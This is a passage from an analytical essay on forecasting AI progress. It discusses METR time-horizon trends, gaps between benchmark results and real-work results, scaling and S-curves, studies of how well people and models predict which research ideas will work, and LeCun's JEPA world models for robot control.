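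This answers the perplexity example fairly well. How far it answers the general argument depends on whether success at METR's tasks carries over to other work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways in which the tasks are unrealistic, most of which METR had acknowledged. A program can score them, they involve no other agents, few limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people come from a small and biased sample. METR has found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

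The November tasks included some that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models are improving at this task. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on it, and that METR now rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

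Combined indices hide similar differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between the two skills equals about five months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. Even a perfect forecast of the overall score could therefore be off by months for either skill.

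Epoch AI's warning that equal gains on its index need not be equal gains in anything else applies more widely. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a similar objection to every measure of AI capability. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the score doesn't show how much better, so in his view it can't show whether progress is accelerating. Fithian's flat stretch illustrates the problem. A forecaster can still predict when a model will reach a particular score without an even scale, as long as the trend is steady and somebody knows what the score means. So Lewis's objection mainly weakens claims about acceleration, while Yudkowsky and Soares's mainly weakens claims about consequences.

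### Tests compared with real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own researchers give to AI agents. At OpenAI the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, which explains some of the gap but leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

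The required success rate also matters a great deal. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that a 50 percent bar does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and that on its own tasks the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. They may not be similar in real work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's success rates for research tasks of two lengths:

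| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

If METR's formula also describes these tasks, and the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) represents the whole band, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are very rough, because each curve rests on two points and 80 percent is far above any of the four rates. But Naam, using more detailed data, also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The date when AI agents will usually manage a day's work unaided is therefore likely to be much later than the 50 percent trend suggests.

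Success also varied with the type of task. OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79 percent in monitoring training runs, but 25 percent in writing software to run finished models.

### Growth that bends

Exponential growth in a real system eventually meets some limit. The result is often an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The simplest is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

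L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Early on, the curve almost coincides with the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The gap between them, as a fraction of the exponential, is exactly y/L, so the curve is 1 percent below the exponential at 1 percent of its ceiling and 10 percent below at 10 percent.

Imagine three time horizons that all start at one hour and at first double every 89 days. The ceilings here are invented for illustration.

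| Time elapsed | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| 2 years | 75 hours | 228 hours | 295 hours |
| 3 years | 98 hours | 835 hours | about 5,050 hours |

After a year the three curves differ by two hours at most, and METR's interval for a model of about that level was 5 to 66 hours, so even a careful fit could not tell them apart. Two years later the largest is more than 50 times the smallest. METR declines to fit an S-curve because tiny differences in the early data would produce wildly different ceilings. It also reports no sign of slowing, and found that an exponential fitted the horizons of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is good evidence that growth was exponential in those years, but weak evidence about the ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve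 would have passed the same test.

Growth can also speed up. In autumn 2026 METR finished an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who instead find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

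Outsiders can't determine whether AI progress has accelerated. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. Whether the trend bends at all therefore depends on the period chosen for comparison.

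### Limits on inputs

The shape of the curve doesn't show where growth will stop, so forecasters look for limits in the inputs: data, power, money and compute. Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. They point to current investment in energy production and in data centres that draw a gigawatt or more. Developers may run out of high-quality human-made text, but Genewein and colleagues expect that they could get past this fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Genewein and colleagues also accept that the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. METR considered only the next 12 months at Anthropic and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data. It had little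 confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review.

Worldwide investment in computing hardware cannot keep growing at its recent rate for another decade, and some smaller budgets are growing much faster. OpenAI estimates that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. If it kept growing at that monthly rate, it would reach nearly $800,000 a day in another year. OpenAI can get better agents while spending far less than that, but any trend in results that depends on this spending will have to slow when the spending growth slows.

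A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that the growth of horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can quickly multiply its spending on reinforcement learning while that share is small by moving money from elsewhere, but once the share is large, the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The prediction remains open. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is somewhat longer than the earlier 89 days, but the two come from different sets of tasks.

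### How past forecasts turned out

Farmer and Lafond could measure the typical size of such errors because they had thousands of old forecasts to compare with actual prices. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting has no comparable set of forecasts with known outcomes. One reason is that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a five-year forecast of a score may be of little use by the time anyone can check it.

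In surveys of researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This is indirect evidence that respondents had not foreseen recent progress, since they would otherwise have had less reason to revise so sharply. However, question wording can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

In one small test, METR's own trend underpredicted progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. When METR first published the trend, in March 2025, the best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about 3.3 hours a year later. The measured value for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the bottom of its interval was 5 hours.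 METR had noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but that estimate rested on only six data points. Doubling every four months would have produced 8 hours, well inside the interval. The estimate based on less data did better this time, but a forecaster who always trusts the last six points will also extrapolate from runs that were due to chance.

Other forecasters overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. According to Naam, it had AI models completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, on a scale like METR's. METR estimated that the best models at that time could handle tasks of about a work week, and that was at a 50 percent success rate. Naam calculates that the scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100 when compared with the tasks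 that OpenAI and Google researchers actually give their agents. The group had warned that horizons on tests and in real work could differ considerably, but it had no data from inside the companies on how much.

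## Can anyone tell in advance which new ideas will work?

AI researchers constantly make small predictions about which ideas will work, because they can't test them all. If they predict well, their opinion of an untested paradigm may be informative even without a trend to extrapolate. Since 2025, several groups have measured this skill in people and in language models by comparing their predictions about experiments with the results.

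### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gathered pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to do things its developers trained it to refuse). Each pair came from a single paper that compared both ideas on the same benchmarks, and the right answer was the idea that won on more of them. The predictor read descriptions of the goal and both ideas, but not the results. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

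The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of these pairs, with five experts on each. Most of the experts had published on their assigned topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, about what a coin flip would achieve. On average, an expert sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 69 percent expected if all five had flipped coins. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent, so they may have had some skill, but not enough to be reliable.

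Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by training it further on 6,000 older pairs, and gave it a tool for finding related papers from before the cut-off. This system got 77 percent of the full test set right, and 64.4 percent of the 45 pairs that the experts judged. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That may be slightly harsh. Language models often pick whichever idea comes first, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, a model that answers at random each time gets 25 percent, and one that chooses arbitrarily but picks the same idea both times gets 50.

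The system did not seem to depend on any single shortcut, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81 percent on pairs where the shortcut would have given the right answer and 69 percent where it would have given the wrong one. One of the larger drops involved novelty, which matters for judging new paradigms. The system was right 82 percent of the time when the winning idea had the more novel conceptual framework, but only 61 percent of the time when the losing idea did, so it seems to have favored novelty somewhat too much.

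Some published results might have been in the model's training data, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Removing ties left 33 comparisons between a new idea and the existing method it was supposed to beat. The system predicted the winner correctly in 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

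In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to teach the skill to much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark results, and kept 869 for testing. They used the same swapped-order rule. One of their models, Qwen3, scored about 25 percent before training, about the same as random guessing, and 77.1 percent afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5, without special training for the task, scored 61.1 percent.

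The 77.1 percent is not quite a forecasting result, because Mule and colleagues divided the ideas on each leaderboard so that the training and test sets covered the same years. The model could therefore learn which kinds of method were winning at the time. They also left out pairs with nearly equal scores. On a harder set of 705 pairs from outside language processing, which came from leaderboards with papers from 2024 onwards and included close calls, their best model got 49.1 percent right. This is better than random answers, but not reliable enough for a research manager to use. The written reasons were also sometimes poor. One version of the model tended to give recency as the reason an idea was better, although the descriptions contained no dates.

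### Predicting how much an idea will help

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is, so Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict scores. They took eight small tasks from past data-science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares in New York, and started each with a working program of middling quality. Three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look reasonable but make it worse. Five leading models then read the program and the proposed change, including the new code, and predicted the new score. The researchers could use 269 of the changes.

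Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82 percent of the time, and Kimi K3 did worst, at 69 percent. Always answering "worse" would have been right a little over half the time. The models were less accurate at predicting the size of the change. The usual measure is R², which is 1 when predictions and outcomes lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It was 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. Bansal and colleagues estimate that running only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve, on average, 70 percent of the gain from the best idea.

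Some predictions were far off. GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in a program that identifies dog breeds, and predicted that this would make the program worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

All five models predicted changes that were too small when the real change was large. For a real improvement of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any good forecaster with incomplete information would show this pattern, because it predicts the average of what might happen and extreme outcomes lie beyond that average, though Bansal and colleagues treat the pattern as a systematic error. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average at every level, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R². The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, higher than its R² of 0.49, so its predictions were, if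 anything, slightly too extreme. Even a good forecaster should therefore expect to underestimate the ideas that turn out to matter most, including any successful new paradigm.

### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers and funders usually judge an idea by reading a proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such judgements hold up. They started with ideas for new prompting methods that expert reviewers had already rated on paper. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, within each participant's preferred topics, to 43 researchers, who ran the experiments and wrote short papers. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

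| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas looked better in every respect, but afterwards they looked slightly worse. The final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores almost certainly was not. Reviewers had often begun by assuming that a method would work and rating how interesting that would be. One said that an idea's success was "pretty hard to predict". The experiments revealed weaknesses that reviewers had overlooked, such as heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods.

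Si and colleagues found that the scores for individual ideas before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was even negative. The steady averages for human ideas don't show that reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones, because the average would stay the same if they overrated half of the ideas and underrated the other half by the same amount. Some of the weakness in the correlations comes from noise, since different people gave the two sets of ratings. Still, a high rating before execution did little to predict how the same idea would be rated after a hundred hours of work.

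### Why a new paradigm is harder to judge

The ideas in these studies were mostly small changes within the current paradigm, such as a new way of prompting an existing model or an extra feature in a working program. The experiments took between a few minutes and three months, and the results showed which idea had done better. A new paradigm may take decades to work, and until it does, nobody can tell whether it has failed or is unfinished. The published ideas were also a selected group, because somebody had already made them work well enough to put in a paper.

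The best systems also learned from thousands of similar cases, and there have been far too few paradigm shifts to train anyone's judgement that way. Even with such training, an older model improved little. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 6,000 pairs as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45 to 54 percent. They suspect that weaker reasoning and a 2021 knowledge cutoff held it back. If recent knowledge of closely related experiments matters that much, a forecaster will struggle with an approach that has few of them.

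A successful new paradigm would presumably win by a wide margin, which could make it easier to judge, because large differences are easier to predict than small ones. Qwen3, after training by Mule and colleagues, was right about 71 percent of the time when two ideas were about one standard deviation apart on a leaderboard, and about 85 percent when they were two or three apart. However, the forecaster doesn't know beforehand that the margin will be wide, and results from one leaderboard may not carry over to a new kind of system. The same model scored far lower outside language processing. The accuracy figures in these studies therefore probably overstate our ability to judge a new paradigm, though nobody has measured by how much.

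### Testing an idea on a small model

A developer who can't predict whether an idea will work can build a small version and test it. Most architectural changes start this way, and the small version is often promising. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested whether such changes still help when someone else tries them. They rebuilt more than 40 modifications of the transformer in a single code base and trained them with the same settings. Their standard model had 223 million parameters. Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference or made the model worse, although their inventors had usually reported improvements.

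The changes that helped were mostly minor, such as replacing one simple function inside the network, or they made the model larger or slower. Others had been developed in the same code base that Narang's team used. This suggests that some published gains depend on details of the software used to test the idea. The team contacted the inventors of 12 modifications to check that it had built them correctly. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it had.

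Another possible explanation is that each modification needs its own training settings. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. They tried 25 configurations, and only two did better than their first attempt. The best reduced the loss (the error in predicting text) from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.18.

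Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), with 19 mostly newer modifications and larger models. Their standard model already included two of the minor changes that had helped in 2021, an example of how successful ideas become part of a paradigm. They trained it three times from different random starting points to see how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven were too close to the standard model to tell. When a team tests 19 ideas, a few will look good by luck, and after the researchers corrected for this, only two of the gains remained.

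They then tried some of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two that had passed, broke down during training in all three attempts. Softpick, the other, still beat the standard model but fell from first place to sixth. First place went to a combination of two changes whose gain at the smaller size could have been due to chance, so a developer who kept only the changes with statistically significant gains in the smaller test would have discarded it.

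The results at 3 billion parameters support new ideas more than the paper's title suggests. All seven of the promising modifications that finished training at this size beat the standard model by at least 0.9 percentage points, more than four times the chance variation at the smaller size. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could have exaggerated all seven gains, though it probably didn't create them unless scores vary much more at the larger size. They also used the same training settings for every modification, which makes the comparison fair but penalises ideas that need different settings.

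A small trial can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax, the step that makes a transformer's attention to different parts of a text add up to one, with a function that lacks this property. The loss was only 2.4 percent higher than the standard model's, but the average score on the 12 tests fell from 48 percent to 32. A developer who looked only at the loss would have thought the new version was nearly as good.

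### Rankings that change with size

To find out how rankings depend on scale, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures in a range of sizes, over 100 models in total. The best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed. These are its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with those of the ordinary transformer:

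| Model size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 to 19 million parameters) | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60 to 79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7 to 1 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2 to 2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The early leads are small enough to be luck, but a team that tested only the two smallest sizes would have seen no sign of the later deficit. Other designs fell further behind. The Performer, for example, uses a form of attention that needs less computation, and its text prediction improved by only 2.7 percent from the base to the large size, compared with 8.4 percent for the transformer. Tay and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer scaled best of the ten designs, though it was not always the best at a given size. They advised caution about spending heavily on designs that drastically change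 how attention works.

This was sensible advice for a developer paying for one expensive run. It also helps explain why there is so little evidence about radical designs at large scale. The models of 2022 were much smaller than today's, and results from ten architectures can't establish how an eleventh will behave. A new architecture could just as well start behind the transformer and improve faster.

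### When two error curves cross

Suppose the established approach's error falls as C^−0.05, where C is training compute. This is the exponent that Kaplan's team found for language models. The newcomer's error falls slightly faster, as C^−0.06, but in a first small trial it is 20 percent higher. If we measure compute in multiples of that trial's budget, the two curves are

established error = C^−0.05

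newcomer error = 1.2 × C^−0.06

The units of error don't matter here. With 100 times the compute the newcomer is still about 15 percent worse, and with 10,000 times it is 9 percent worse. It catches up when the two errors are equal, which means that

C^0.01 = 1.2

Raising both sides to the power of 100 gives C = 1.2^100, or about 8 × 10^7. The new method needs about 80 million times the compute of the first trial to match the existing one.

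This number is extremely sensitive to the gap between the exponents, which is 0.01 here. The newcomer catches up once budgets have grown by a factor of 1.2^(1/gap). The last column of the table shows how long that would take if budgets grew by a factor of 3.75 a year, the rate that follows from Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and investment.

| Gap between exponents | Compute needed, relative to the first trial | Years of growth |
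|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 2 × 10^5 | 9 |
| 0.010 | 8 × 10^7 | 14 |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10^15 | 28 |
| 0 | never catches up | never |

An error of 0.005 in the gap therefore moves the crossover by years in one direction and by more than a decade in the other. A developer could shorten the wait by going straight from a cheap trial to the largest budget available today, but would need to be confident enough to pay for it.

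Small trials can easily produce an error of this size. Suppose a team trains both architectures at two budgets, one 100 times the other, and estimates each exponent from the two losses. When Narang and colleagues repeated short training runs, the ordinary transformer's loss varied by about 0.2 percent and the Universal Transformer's by 1.5 percent. With that much noise, the typical error in the gap is

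√(2 × 0.015² + 2 × 0.002²) / ln(100) ≈ 0.005

Almost all of it comes from the newcomer. More runs would reduce it but would not correct for poor settings. Narang's team adjusted the Universal Transformer's configuration and lowered its loss by almost 6 percent. If the newcomer in our example improved that much at every size, its initial disadvantage would shrink from 20 percent to about 13 percent, and the crossover would move from 8 × 10^7 to about 2.5 × 10^5 times the first budget. Researchers have spent years tuning the transformer, so a new approach is likely to be less well tuned at first.

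The example is also simplified. It assumes that both curves keep the same shape over eight orders of magnitude, ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove, and treats lower loss as success, which the softmax test by Zhao's team shows is risky. After the crossover, the new approach's advantage would grow slowly. With ten times the compute used at the crossover, its error would be only 2.3 percent lower than the established approach's.

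### The hardware lottery

Whether an approach looks promising also depends on the hardware and software available at the time. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of the same name. The term describes an idea succeeding because it suits those tools, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea can also fail because it doesn't suit them.

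Neural networks are her main example. By 1989 researchers had most of the basic method behind modern image recognition. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a multilayer network to read handwritten postcode digits, using the same general procedure for adjusting connections that developers use today. The network had about 10,000 adjustable parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. It worked well on digits, but researchers couldn't yet train much larger networks, and many preferred other methods for most of the next two decades.

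The obstacle was partly the kind of processor. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications can happen at the same time. Ordinary processors are good at long sequences of varied instructions but do comparatively few calculations at once. Graphics processors do thousands at once because computer games need the same calculation for every point on the screen. Their makers were competing for gamers, and the benefit to neural networks was accidental.

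In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week. In that year's ImageNet competition, where programs name the objects in photographs, the network's top five guesses left out the correct answer 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The same year, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

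Like the observer of the perceptron in 1971, a forecaster in 1995 could have been right that neural networks had no clear advantage on the computers of the day, but wrong to dismiss them. The core of the approach behind the 2012 network was over twenty years old, though the network also relied on better hardware, more than a million labelled photographs and several improvements in training.

The lottery continues in milder forms. Modifications succeeded when they had been developed in the code base that Narang's team used, which looks like a software version of the lottery. The transformer-specific chips that worried Rush are a hardware version.

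Supporters of any failed approach can misuse Hooker's argument by claiming that the right machine has not arrived yet. They should be able to name what is missing and show that the approach improves as it gets more of it. A failed trial is stronger evidence against an approach when a workable one would have been more likely to pass. Suppose a forecaster gives an approach a 20 percent chance of ever working. If a workable approach would fail the trial 90 percent of the time because the hardware is unsuitable, a failure should lower the forecast only to 18 percent. If a workable approach would fail just 10 percent of the time, a failure should lower the forecast to 2 percent.

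## What do today's alternatives to large language models have to show?

Several groups are trying approaches that they hope will replace LLMs. LeCun is building world models. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and David Silver want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. Marcus and François Chollet want to combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs, and Sutskever has not disclosed his method. Success at small scale would not show that any of these approaches can replace LLMs, because the ranking of methods often changes with scale. A series of successes at increasing scale would at least give forecasters a trend to extrapolate, and LeCun's approach comes closest to having such a series.

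### LeCun's case against language models

The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports LeCun's argument that LLMs imitate the structure of language without grounding in the physical world and keep no lasting memory of their experiences. He accepts that they are becoming very good at writing code but doesn't think this will lead to human-level intelligence. In Paris in September 2026, he repeated that LLMs are not a viable path to it, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

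LeCun's alternative is a world model, which he told a podcast lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Other people use the term differently. The Associated Press reports that Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, distinguishes three kinds of world model. Renderers produce realistic-looking scenes, simulators reproduce the physical structure of a world, and planners, the kind LeCun wants, predict what a robot should do.

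### How JEPA works

A video model can learn by predicting the pixels of missing frames, but many details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable. A JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) predicts a compressed description of the frames, which can leave such details out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA at Meta on more than a million hours of video. One network, the encoder E, turns video into lists of numbers called features. The researchers hid parts of each video and had a second network, the predictor P, estimate the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. If y is the full video and x is the visible part, training reduces

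error = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

E′ is a copy of the encoder E that gradually follows E's changes during training. Without this copy, the encoder could learn to give every video the same features, which would make the predictor always right but the features useless. To prevent this, training adjusts E and P to match the target but never adjusts the target to match the prediction.

The resulting encoder had a billion parameters and did well at recognising motion, but it had learned nothing about the effects of a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with the matching record of the arm's movements. The predictor estimates the features of the next frame after a given action.

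A person gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program samples 800 possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those whose predicted features are closest to the photograph's. It then samples new actions similar to those. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the chosen action and the program starts again from the camera's new image. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

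### What the robots can do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model they had trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

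Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the true success rate behind the 80 percent could be from about 58 to 92 percent. The researchers also helped the system by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one for the pick-and-place tasks, and by trying several camera positions until they found one that worked well. Without the intermediate photographs, the system would have to plan much further ahead, which is harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

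Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, to control the arm. It took four minutes to plan each action and failed every pick-and-place trial. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is wasteful. However, the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so someone with more experience might get better results.

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, reported on a family of larger predictors. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and gave each model only a photograph of the final result. They also tested π0.5, a model that takes written instructions and learns to output robot actions directly. These are the success rates on a real arm:

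| Task | RoboJEPA, 4 billion | RoboJEPA, 8 billion | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 60% | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 21% | 27% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison with π0.5 is loose, because the models receive their goals in different forms and were trained differently. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the data used to tune it. Still, π0.5 did about twice as well on the hardest task, and models of its type usually start from a pretrained vision-language model, so they are related to the LLMs LeCun wants to replace.

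### A first curve to extrapolate

*RoboJEPA* also contains the first scaling law that anyone has tested on larger JEPA models than the ones used to fit it. The error L is the average difference between predicted and actual features over nine steps, and C is training compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

Here E is the error that more compute cannot remove. In an ordinary power law, γ is zero. When γ is positive, the removable error falls faster and faster as compute grows. Zholus and colleagues fitted this formula and three others to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then tested their predictions on models with 4 and 8 billion. On real-robot recordings, this formula missed by 0.0006 and the ordinary power law by 0.0020. They chose this formula because it did best on the two larger models, so the test slightly favors it.

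With this curve, a forecaster can estimate for the first time how fast JEPA will improve, and the estimate is not very encouraging. At 10^22 arithmetic operations, the ordinary power law and the better formula both give an error of about 0.23. At 10^25, roughly 100 times the largest training run, the ordinary law gives 0.20, but the better formula gives 0.22, almost the same as it gives for the largest run. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with the current data and training method.

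A change in training method has already moved that limit. In one simulated task, the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, and models with 300 million parameters often beat models with a billion. The researchers had trained all of them to build on their own predictions for only two steps, which is too few for planning a detour. When they raised this to ten steps in the last phase of training, the results improved steadily with compute and the estimated floor on the error fell. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have concluded that larger models don't help. The predictors also did not scale predictably until the researchers replaced the V-JEPA 2 encoder with version 2.1.

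As with LLMs, the error falls smoothly as training compute grows, while skills appear at different amounts of compute. Models could steer the arm to a position after about 10^20 training operations, and could do so while holding an object after 3 × 10^20. Getting around an obstacle took between 10^21 and 10^22. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10^22. Not counting the training of the encoder, the largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

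*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares the first V-JEPA with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on 11 times as many video clips for 2.8 times as many steps. The extra data helped the model with unfamiliar kinds of video but did not improve its ability to tell which way time runs. On that measure, even the weakest V-JEPA beat the best model trained in another way, by 63.1 to 60.7. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, as LeCun says, but there is no upward trend in this skill to extrapolate.

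All these results are about video and robot arms. Transformer reports that LeCun's supporters hope world models will eventually handle abstract goals, such as entering a new market, by breaking them into ever smaller steps. *H-JEPA* (2026), by Wancong Zhang, LeCun and three colleagues, tests such a hierarchy on visual control tasks. An upper level makes coarse, long-range predictions, which become intermediate goals for the level below, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). The hierarchy planned better than a single level and used a fraction of the computation. It could remove the need for a person to supply intermediate photographs, but planning a business is a very different problem from visual control.

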